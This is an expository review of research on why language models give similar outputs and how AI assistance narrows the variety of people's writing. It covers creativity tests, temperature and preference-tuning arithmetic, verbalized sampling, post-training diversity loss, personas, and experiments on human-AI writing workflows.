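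The better of the two models identified the right background for 73 percent of abstracts from 2015 or earlier, but 63 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Most of the decline came before chatbots; accuracy fell significantly between the earliest period and 2016–2022, when automatic translation improved greatly. The further drop after 2022 was not significant for either model.

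The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of chatbots, because with 400 abstracts per period it would often fail to detect a drop of less than about 9 percentage points. The labels are also estimates, because Utami and Sasano inferred authors' backgrounds from their names and the countries where they worked.

Japanese and Korean writers became much harder to identify, while Chinese and French writers did not follow the general decline. British English also became harder to recognize, and the models mostly misclassified it as American. That fits the prediction that AI pulls writing toward American norms. Contrary to that prediction, French, German and Italian authors began using "a" and "the" less often, closer to the lower rates once typical of East Asian authors. Utami and Sasano interpret this as a move toward a neutral style that language models tend to produce, rather than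 toward native English.

When recent language models rewrote the abstracts, accuracy fell by more than it had between the periods. The abstracts published by 2025 therefore kept more of their authors' habits than they would have if everyone had accepted a full AI rewrite.

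## Why language models give similar outputs

Chatbots can narrow the range of ideas in a large group only if they give many of its members similar answers. Several research teams have tested whether they do by comparing the models' own answers.

### Models and people on the same tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 22 language models and to 102 people on Prolific. One test asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a fork. Another gave a starting word and asked them to keep adding the next word that came to mind. The third asked for ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible. To compare variety, they used only seven of the models, each from a different company, so that models from the same company could not inflate the similarity.

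The table shows how original individual answers were and the average distance between two answers. Distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a higher distance means more variety.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance, models | Distance, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

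The models scored higher than the average person on two tests and lower on the word chain. On all three, their answers were much more alike than people's, with effect sizes from 1.4 to 2.2. The unrelated-words test gives the clearest comparison because every response is ten single words, so sentence style can't make the answers alike. On the unusual-uses test, the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1 when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, so phrasing probably explains part of that difference between models and people.

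Some of the people may have used a chatbot, but that would have made their answers more alike and narrowed the gap between people and models. Their answers were also about as varied as those collected before ChatGPT.

Five versions of Meta's Llama model were barely more alike (an average distance of 0.441) than models from unrelated companies (0.445). Five models are too few to detect a modest difference, but the result suggests that much of the similarity comes from something the companies have in common.

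### The "Artificial Hivemind"

People rarely ask chatbots to take creativity tests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead used 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail.

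Models often repeated themselves. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a line of phone cases. Two models produced the same nine-word motto, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the match is less surprising than one between models from different companies.

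The overlap between models is less striking than these scores suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request that expressed different ideas scored about as high as the lowest scores here.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures needs no cutoff. They pooled 1,250 answers to a request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model's answers resembled only each other, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, the 50 would come from about 22. The models' answers therefore overlap considerably but still differ from model to model.

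The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. The weaver was the fourth most common comparison, at 13.6 percent, and more than twenty other comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. When Schaeffer and colleagues labeled answers from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent.

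A model that gives one dominant answer and many rare ones has a different problem from a model that gives only two answers. If the model already produces the rare answers, changing the prompt's wording or the model's settings may make them appear more often without retraining. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

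People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a sample of human answers might favor that metaphor as heavily as language models' answers do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such a sample from crowdworkers but abandoned the effort because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Are newer models more alike?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. Outputs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had found, so the repetition persisted in newer models.

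*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' outputs became more similar over time, using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It compared each model only with those that other companies released at around the same time. The average distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the everyday requests from *Artificial Hivemind*.

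The first drop is large, but it may not all come from convergence of ideas. Patel and colleagues treated each model's whole list of uses as one text and did not control for length. If newer models write longer lists, that alone could explain some of the drop.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using one release from each family in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10 percent, in line with Patel and colleagues' result. But when Qiu and colleagues matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6 percent. The families also came to share slightly less wording and to differ more in how they opened and closed an answer.

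Qiu and colleagues compared the two measures with people's ratings of how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The sentence-by-sentence measure correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.61) than whole-text embeddings did (0.42). Newer models may therefore raise the same broad themes but say more varied things about them.

Each model family also became more repetitive. A model's similarity to itself changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of them its answers became more alike. This matters most for a class or an office where everyone uses the same chatbot.

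Using several chatbots should make the answers somewhat more varied. Across 18 current models, two answers from different models were 1.7 times as far apart as two answers from the same model by the embedding measure, and 1.2 times as far apart by the sentence measure. Most of these models were small or inexpensive, so the figures may not hold for the largest ones.

### Overlapping training data

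Many companies train their models on much of the same web text, including Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) names this overlap, along with similar designs and training methods, as a likely reason for similar answers. If people writing on the web compare time to a river more often than to anything else, every model trained on their text will probably learn that a river is the most likely metaphor for time.

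This would explain why models from unrelated companies are about as alike as the Llama models are, but the evidence is indirect. A causal test would require training several models from scratch, some on the same text and some on different text, and comparing their answers. None of the studies here included such a test, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

Patterns are easier to trace to the much smaller collections of text that developers use after the initial training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. This evidence is unusually specific, but it concerns one pattern in one model. Retraining the model without those stories would show whether they were the only source.

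### Picking likely words

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favors likely words when it picks the next one. The software raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that two users get the same answer is the sum of the squares, 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38 percent. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the chance of a match rises to 50 percent.

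Researchers can test how temperature affects the similarity of outputs by changing it and leaving everything else the same. Azad and Baten did this with three models on three creative tasks. In all nine combinations, the answers varied more at the highest temperature they tried than at the lowest.

Sampling can't be the main cause of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues found heavy repetition at a temperature of 1, which adds no preference for likely words beyond the model's own. Their software did discard the least likely words, but together these had at most about a tenth of the probability at each step. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues also found that models kept giving similar answers at high temperatures. They attribute part of the loss of variety to chat templates, the hidden markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins.

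Developers can't just keep raising the temperature, because the text becomes incoherent. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, one word makes sense and has a probability of 0.99, while a thousand nonsensical words share the remaining 0.01. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The square root of 0.99 is about 0.995, while the square root of each tiny probability is about 0.003, and a thousand of those add up to about 3.2. After rescaling, the chance of a nonsensical word rises from 1 percent to 76 percent.

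Min-p sampling is meant to prevent this by discarding any word that is far less likely than the top one. Jiang and colleagues combined it with a temperature of 2, and the share of cases with similarity above 0.8 fell from 79 to about 61 percent. The higher temperature may have caused that drop. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the people who rated texts for min-p's developers did not find the min-p texts more varied than texts from ordinary sampling. The remaining repetition is therefore weak evidence about whether other methods could work.

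### How preference tuning sharpens a model's choices

Preference tuning usually has two aims. It tries to earn the model a high reward, a score that predicts how well people would rate an answer, and it tries to keep the model close to its starting point, which for simplicity we can take to be the base model. A number called β (beta) sets how much the second aim counts. The best balance between the two is:

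**tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This is true only if reward − β × ln(tuned probability ÷ base probability) is the same for every answer. Setting that expression equal to a constant and solving for the tuned probability gives the formula.

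Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add an assumption about the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward has two parts:

**reward = quality + α × ln(base probability)**

The second part is typicality bias, a preference for text that the base model finds likely, and α (alpha) is its strength. Putting this reward into the first formula gives:

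**tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α ÷ β) × exp(quality ÷ β)**

For equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels. The tuned probability is then proportional to the base probability raised to a power greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have cubes of 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each cube by their sum, 0.16, gives the tuned probabilities.

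| | River | Thief | Weaver | Chance that two users get the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% |
| **Tuned model** | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 64% |

The raters in this example think the metaphors are equally good, but a slight preference for the familiar is enough to make them favor the river. Tuning then amplifies that preference.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this preference using HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request, each pair matched on correctness score, and found that raters judged the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality.

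This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but quality involves more than correctness. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more typical and more useful, so part of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference. The estimate also can't be used to predict the power in a real model, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token (a word or word fragment), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. A causal test would remove the bias from the ratings, retrain the model and check whether variety returns.

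Tuning would narrow a model's outputs even without typicality bias. If two answers are equally likely at first and raters prefer one by a margin of 2β, the formula gives that answer 88 percent of the probability.

The same arithmetic shows when tuning makes two companies' models more alike. Suppose a second base model gives the river a probability of 0.3, the thief 0.5 and the weaver 0.2. Before tuning, the two models would give the same answer 34 percent of the time. After tuning with a power of 3, the first model mostly answers river and the second mostly answers thief, so matches fall to 27 percent. Under these assumptions, tuning makes each model repeat itself more, but it makes two models more alike only if the same answers were already the likeliest in both. Overlapping training data matters because it makes the same answers likely in both models. This could also explain how newer models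 became more repetitive individually without becoming more like one another in every respect.

Qiu and colleagues compared two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training and found that their answers became more similar during preference tuning. The embedding distance between the answers fell from 0.252 to 0.172. However, both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar tuning data could have caused the convergence.

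### Undoing the sharpening

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, instead of one joke. They reason that a tuned model answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but should answer a request for several with a typical range, which is closer to what the base model learned. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models kept answering California or Texas. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for a full distribution, its probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

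In creative writing, this method, called verbalized sampling, produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7 percent. However, the model has to write several answers for each one used, and quality drops if the user asks for too many at once.

Verbalized sampling may not need the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request to list many answers, using simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 93 percent of the possibilities and the original verbalized prompt covered 78 percent. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 percent. Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling probably comes from having the model write its answers in one reply,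 where each answer can depend on the earlier ones.

Neither kind of request helps if every user gets the same five jokes and takes the first. Software could avoid this by picking one answer at random for each user.

Rewording a request can also help, and a company can do this in the hidden instructions it gives its chatbot before each conversation. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on twelve topics, including an instruction to act as a poet known for startling imagery. By most embedding measures, the answers became more varied. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea made up about 35 percent of the answers the researchers could classify, down from 48 percent. But they did not detect an increase in the effective number of ideas or test whether the metaphors were any good. Wenger and Kenett got a similarly partial result by telling models to be original and bold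 and promising them $200 for the top score. The average distance between models on the unusual-uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people.

Developers can also reward variety during training. DARLING, a method from 2025, combines a score for an answer's quality with a score for how much its meaning differs from the model's other answers to the same request. Suppose a model writes ten equally good metaphors for time, eight comparing it to a river and two to a thief. Each river metaphor differs from two of the others, and each thief metaphor differs from eight. If the reward is quality multiplied by the share of other answers that differ, a thief metaphor gets four times the reward of a river metaphor. This advantage shrinks as thief metaphors become more common, and a bizarre but bad metaphor gets little reward because its quality score is low.

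Newer methods try to let developers request variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with a set of labels, so that different labels produce different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also lets developers steer a model toward different good answers, and reports that this preserves variety during later training on math and code. Much of the interest in these methods comes from problem solving, where a model learns little from its failures if it keeps trying the same approach.

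### Training on other models' answers

Before preference tuning, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Other models often write those examples. This could make models more alike by narrowing the range of each one's outputs and by passing the same habits to all of them. Jiang and colleagues mention such data as a possible reason for the overlap between different companies' models, but could not test it because the companies keep their training details private.

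Olmo 3 is more open. Its developers published several versions of the model, and published it after each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared these releases on 15 tasks. The Think version learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix that included answers from several OpenAI models. The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

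| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards for answers a program can check | +4 | −5 |
| **Variety left** | **38** | **34** |

Preference tuning removed a lot of variety from Instruct but little from Think, which had already lost most of it. Comparing the same model before and after each stage is closer to a causal test than comparing unrelated models. The Instruct result agrees with Padmakumar and He's experiment, in which the tuned model reduced the variety of people's essays more than the base model did. But the Think result shows that most of the loss doesn't always happen during preference tuning.

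The number of teachers seems to matter. Instruct started from the Think model after its first training stage, and Instruct's broader examples typically restored 40 percent of the variety that Think had lost. However, the two sets of examples also differed in style and in the tasks they covered, and the researchers did not vary the number of teachers separately. Both versions ended up with about a third of the base model's variety, so the broader data seems to have delayed the loss more than it prevented it.

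Training a model to imitate examples doesn't have to make its outputs less varied, and could make them more varied if the examples are varied enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. However, models trained on AI text over several generations may degrade, a problem known as model collapse.

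The loss of variety came with gains in quality. A language model acting as judge rated stories from the finished Think and Instruct versions above the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. A third version of Olmo 3, which skipped both imitation and preference tuning, kept about 93 percent of the base model's variety overall and nearly all of it on stories, but its stories were no better than the base model's. It solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school math problems, compared with 93 percent for Think.

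Some of the lost variety also consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83 percent remained on a test of following precise instructions. So even on tasks with a clear standard for answers, the share of the loss that affects correct answers varies widely.

On the story task, Think's vocabulary became far more varied than the base model's while its meanings became less varied, so word counts would have missed much of the change. Moon and colleagues found the same combination in college admissions essays. According to Dhingra, current models also tend to put several viewpoints into one answer. This can make each answer broader while leaving less difference between answers, so comparing answers can hide the added breadth.

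Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't restore the lost variety only by changing how people use the finished model, because making Think answer without its usual reasoning brought back almost none of it. That result rules out one remedy, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking for several answers at once restored much more variety.

### Testing a model before release

Most evidence of narrowing comes from experiments on models that are already in use. In May 2026, Azad and Baten proposed a cheaper check that a developer could run before release. The developer collects answers to a task from people working without AI and has the model answer the same task many times. The developer then divides the average distance between the model's answers by the average distance between the people's answers. A ratio of 1 or more means the model's answers are at least as varied as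 the people's, and a ratio of 0.5 means they are half as far apart on average.

They ran this test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using very short stories, advertising slogans for a phone and unusual uses for objects. All nine ratios were below 1. The lowest they highlight was 0.18, for GPT-5.4's slogans. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' study, this test has a human baseline. The human slogans were new, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Fifty answers per task were enough, since the estimates barely changed after the fortieth.

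How varied a model's answers appear depends on the measure, though. On unusual uses, Claude's ratio was 0.31 with embeddings but 0.72 when Azad and Baten sorted the answers by idea. By the second measure, GPT-5.4 scored 0.87 and Gemini 0.94, close to human variety.

Developers can also use the test to compare remedies. Azad and Baten had each model answer as 32 personalities, covering every combination of high and low scores on five standard traits. Eight of the nine ratios rose. GPT-5.4's ratio for slogans went from 0.18 to 0.93, and Claude's from 0.67 to 0.96. These ratios measure only variety, so developers would still have to check that the new slogans were as good as the old ones.

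The basic version of the test gives the model the same instructions every time and leaves out users' own requests and edits. The ratio is therefore more useful for choosing between two versions of a model than for predicting how much either would reduce the variety in people's writing.

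## How users, incentives and tools change the effect

A repetitive model makes a group's work more alike only if people keep much of what it gives them. How much they keep depends on their habits, whether they gain anything by being different, and whether the tool offers a few ideas or a finished draft. Researchers can vary the incentives and the tool without changing the model.

### Why people stay close to the first suggestion

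Design researchers were studying fixation long before chatbots. In a typical experiment, only some designers see an example solution before they start, and they tend to reuse its features, sometimes including its flaws. Fixation narrows each person's range of ideas, but it makes a group's work more alike only if the members see similar examples. A chatbot can show nearly the same example to millions of people.

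Mikeda describes how this could happen in everyday use. Someone who opens a chatbot before deciding what to say will probably make a generic request, because even that produces fluent text. When many people make similar requests, they get the same few likely answers. If the first answer is good, looking for a different one takes effort and brings no obvious reward, so people polish what they have. With practice they get better at steering the chatbot, but not at judging whether the result is original.

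Mikeda based this theory on other researchers' findings and did not test it. In one of the experiments it draws on, by Anderson and colleagues, people took 48 percent of the responsibility for ideas they had with ChatGPT, compared with 64 percent for ideas they had with creativity cards. People who feel that an idea is only half theirs may have less reason to rework it.

Asking for a whole draft gives the model the most influence, and it is common. In two trials by Jo and Raghavan, 91 percent of story writers and 83 percent of people writing product pitches asked the AI for at least one complete draft.

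### Paying people to be original

Jo and Raghavan designed those trials to test whether people would make their work more distinctive if they had a reason to. In the first, 200 people on Prolific each wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, using a list of its features.

Both trials had a two-by-two design. Half of the participants wrote alone, and half had a chat window with GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once. Within each of these groups, half expected a bonus for originality and half expected one for technical quality. The originality groups read that they were competing for a bonus that only the most original entries would earn. The quality groups read that anyone who met the standard would get one. Everyone later received the same small bonus, so only the promise could have affected the writing.

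The AI's first drafts were very alike, and many stories opened with a phrase such as "I woke up in". By the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. The table shows how much of the drafts' extra similarity remained in the finished stories, as measured by one widely used embedding model.

| Story trial | First AI drafts, compared with unaided stories | Final AI-assisted stories, compared with unaided stories | Extra similarity that remained |
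|---|---|---|---|
| **Bonus for quality** | +0.196 | +0.062 | 32% |
| **Bonus for originality** | +0.221 | +0.043 | 19% |

People therefore removed most of the sameness themselves, even when they expected no reward for originality. Five of the other six embedding models gave similar or lower percentages, and the sixth showed no clear difference between the AI drafts and the unaided stories. The recovery may have been large partly because story writers spent up to five minutes planning before they could use the AI, so they already had an idea of their own.

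But editing did not remove all of the similarity. Across both trials and both kinds of bonus, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 embedding comparisons. The AI-assisted pitches, unlike the stories, also stayed more alike in wording, probably because they were short and had to describe the same camera.

The promise of a bonus for originality had a clear effect only in the second trial, where AI users who expected one wrote significantly more varied pitches on six of the seven embedding measures. In the story trial, five of the seven differences were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant. With only 50 people per group, that trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In both trials, AI users who were promised the bonus still produced less varied writing than people working alone.

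The quality-bonus groups that wrote pitches knew their grade depended on covering the camera's features, which gave them a reason to list the same facts. Some of the gap between the quality and originality groups may therefore come from the quality bonus making the pitches more alike. The originality groups also read different instructions, including advice to find their own voice, so the trials can't show how much the money itself mattered.

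People who expected an originality bonus kept using the AI but copied less from it. In their typical pitch, 67 percent of the three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87 percent in the quality group. People's own editing probably accounts for most of the gain in variety, and more careful prompts seem to have helped less. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50 percent longer on their prompts without a matching gain in variety, while pitch writers spent little extra time on theirs and gained much more.

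Experience with AI did not help people write more distinctive stories. Story writers who copied more than the typical participant rated their experience of writing with AI at 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.26 for those who copied less, and their stories were more alike. This fits Mikeda's prediction that people learn to steer a chatbot without learning to judge originality. However, participants chose how much to copy, so those who copied little may have been more confident writers, and some objected to using AI in fiction.

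The originality groups' texts were more varied than the quality groups', but a language model gave them modestly lower marks for technical quality. Lower quality doesn't fully explain the extra variety, because among pitches with the same mark, those from the originality group were still more varied.

### Ideas, drafts and finishing touches

People may copy less when they want to be original, and a tool could also reduce copying by giving them less to copy. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested this with 644 people, about half of them native English speakers. Each person wrote four metaphors for unpleasant experiences, such as living in a very messy room, and briefly explained them.

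One group wrote without AI. A second group first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, with explanations, and could use, change or ignore them. A third group had to come up with a metaphor before GPT-4o suggested five ways to explain it. The table shows how similar a metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group, so a higher score means less variety.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
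| **No AI** | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| **AI suggests metaphors** | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| **AI suggests explanations only** | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI-generated metaphors made both groups' work more alike, while AI-generated explanations barely changed the variety of the metaphors. Dong and Yakura conclude that people should supply the ideas and let AI refine how they express them.

People in the third group had already written their metaphors when the AI's suggestions appeared, which makes the result less surprising. When the researchers analyzed each metaphor together with its explanation, responses from both AI groups were less varied than those from the group without AI, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other. Introducing AI late preserved variety in what people had already written, but the part it helped with still converged.

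Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers', perhaps because the non-native speakers had 34 different first languages among them. Among people who saw AI metaphors, the difference was not statistically significant. But this doesn't show that AI narrowed the gap, because the change in the gap was not statistically significant either.

Non-native speakers could choose to work with the AI in their own language and have it translate the result. The 84 who did so wrote more varied metaphors than those who used English (0.421 compared with 0.427). This option is easy to use and worth testing further, but the difference is tiny, and people who chose their own language may have differed in other ways.

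The experiment also shows why people might choose the kind of help that makes the group's work less varied. On 100-point scales, AI metaphors raised ratings for fit and explanation by 3 to 4 points in both language groups, and raised native speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise by nearly 5 points. When AI suggested only explanations, native speakers' ratings rose by about 3 points on each measure, and non-native speakers' ratings had no detectable gain.

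Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, studied longer work with more steps. Each story began with a plan and a draft, then went through two rounds of feedback and revision. For some stories a different person did each step, and for others GPT-4 Turbo did them all. The human stories were much more varied than the AI stories (0.53 compared with 0.19, where 0 means identical), but raters found them less creative (4.35 compared with 5.10 out of 7).

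The researchers then gave people one role in the AI chain. The variety of the final stories depended heavily on which role people took.

| People's role in the AI chain | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| **Revising** | 0.40 |
| **Planning** | 0.36 |
| **Writing the draft** | 0.28 |
| **Giving feedback** | 0.21 |

People's feedback added almost no variety, probably because the AI could ignore it. Their drafts added more, but two rounds of AI revision then removed much of it. Their plans survived better. AI revisions mostly reworded the text and added detail, which leaves a plot in place, while people more often removed or replaced parts of the story. When people did the revising, their changes came last, so no AI could smooth them over.

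Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best compromise. It recovered roughly half of the variety missing from the AI chains, and they found no loss of creativity. It took one human contribution per story, while revising took two. Human-revised stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four kinds, at 4.54. But there were only about two dozen chains of each kind, and the differences in creativity were not statistically significant, so any creative advantage of planning over revising is uncertain.

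The AI chains were probably more alike than they needed to be, because the researchers used a low temperature and the same random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices) throughout. With a higher temperature and new seeds, the stories became more varied, but still less varied than those from the human chains.

A third experiment, by Nguyen and colleagues, seems to contradict the advice that ideas should come from people. Participants wrote very short stories and hypotheses about odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one. When AI supplied ideas of three to five words and people wrote the answers, the hypotheses were more varied than unaided ones and the stories only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the answers, variety was lower on both tasks.

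The most likely explanation is that these AI "ideas" left much more to the writer. A phrase such as "dying galaxy" could lead to many hypotheses, whereas a suggested metaphor is already most of the finished work. Doshi and Hauser's three-sentence ideas, which also made people's stories more similar, fall in between. The effect therefore seems to depend more on how much of the final work the AI determines than on whether it helps first or last.

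### More assistants and more personas

Another approach is to vary what people get from AI. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from one AI assistant with feedback from two. The 247 participants each wrote an argumentative and a creative essay, with about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some got brief feedback from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some got it from both. For creative essays, one assistant focused on imagination and voice and the other on structure. For argumentative essays, one raised objections and the other checked logic and evidence.

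The researchers extracted the main points from each essay and compared them across people. Average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Only the increase with one assistant was statistically significant.

The direct comparison between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), so the benefit of a second assistant is promising but unproven. The design also can't separate the effect of using two models from the effect of giving them different roles. A single chatbot that alternated between the roles might do as well.

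Having two assistants did not detectably change essay quality. On a five-point scale, essays scored 0.33 points higher with one assistant than without AI, and 0.23 points higher with two. But more people felt overwhelmed or confused with two, and one person said that suggestions from both assistants were distracting.

A tool can also vary its answers without showing each person more of them. Nguyen and colleagues did this by using five models and giving them random personas, such as a fan of crime novels in Washington, D.C. The table compares this mixture with a single model without personas, in both cases when everyone used AI. The figures are changes in variety as a percentage of the variety of unaided work.

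| What the AI does | Hypotheses | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an answer that people copy | +44 | +46 |
| Edits people's drafts | +14 | +18 |
| Writes answers from people's ideas | +13 | +18 |
| Writes drafts that people edit | +4 | +14 |
| Suggests ideas, and people write the answers | −2 | +8 |

Mixing models and personas helps most when people copy the AI's answers, because all the variety then comes from the AI. It adds little when people write the answers themselves. For copied answers, personas contributed more to the gain than the extra models did. This is useful because a developer can add personas to one model without running several.

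In a smaller test, three human judges sorted sets of 20 hypotheses by idea. On average, they found 7.5 different ideas in the unaided sets, 1.8 in the sets from GPT-5.4 alone, and 7.2 in the sets from a mixture of ten other models with personas. The mixture restored almost all of the variety, but the test covered only two questions.

Personas have worked less well in other experiments. Dong and Yakura created a persona for each of their 644 writers, based on details such as age, native language, education and politics, and had three models write metaphors using those personas. The most varied set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about 75 percent of the variety of the metaphors people wrote without AI. Li and colleagues also found that personas made AI stories more varied, but not as varied as human ones. A list of demographic facts may not do much to make a model's writing original, and those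 experiments also used one model at a time.

Both ways of using personas have a practical weakness. People usually want a chatbot to respond to their own request, and may not want an answer from the viewpoint of a random stranger. That may not matter for brainstorming, but a personal essay is supposed to express the writer's own viewpoint.

### What happens as more people use AI

The effect on a group depends both on how many people use AI and on how much of their work it determines. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in one model. Suppose that a share *x* of the group uses AI, and that a share λ (lambda) of those people's work resembles what the AI would write alone, while the rest resembles unaided work. The share of AI-like work in the whole group, s = λx, then takes the place of *x* in their formula for the average difference between two texts. Let H be the average difference between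 two unaided works and A the average difference between two AI works. If an AI work differs from an unaided one about as much as two unaided works differ from each other, the formula simplifies to:

**H − s²(H − A)**

The loss of variety then grows with the square of the share of the group that copies the AI. In the hypothesis task, GPT-5.4's answers had 33 percent of the variety of unaided answers. The group would lose 67 percent of its variety if everyone copied them, but only a quarter of that, about 17 percent, if half did.

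The same arithmetic explains why editing can help so much. If everyone uses AI but only half of the resulting work is AI-like, the loss is again about 17 percent. Treating each work as either AI-like or human is a simplification, but it fits Jo and Raghavan's finding that most people either copied heavily or hardly at all.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the model by using it to predict the variety in combinations of tool and task that they had left out when fitting it. Its average error was 0.016, about half that of a version based only on the number of people using AI. Most of their data came from separate groups of people with and without AI, which they mixed in different proportions to imitate rising adoption. To check this method, they also offered one kind of AI help to each of three groups of 50 people, who could accept it or work alone. The table compares each whole group, including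 the people who declined, with people who had no AI.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Variety | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 84% | 124% | 60% |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 94% | 103% | 79% |
| Ideas only | 67% | 105% | 95% | 88% |

When half the group could copy finished answers, variety fell by 16 percent, close to the simplified formula's prediction. In all three groups, quality was lower than the mixing method predicted, probably because people who accept AI help differ from those who decline it.

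In the table, finished answers saved the most time and raised quality the most, but they also reduced the group's variety the most. Offering only ideas avoided this loss of variety, but people saved much less time and the average quality was slightly below that of unaided work. Offering only ideas is still the best-supported choice when a group needs many different ideas, provided the ideas offered are short enough for people to develop in their own way.

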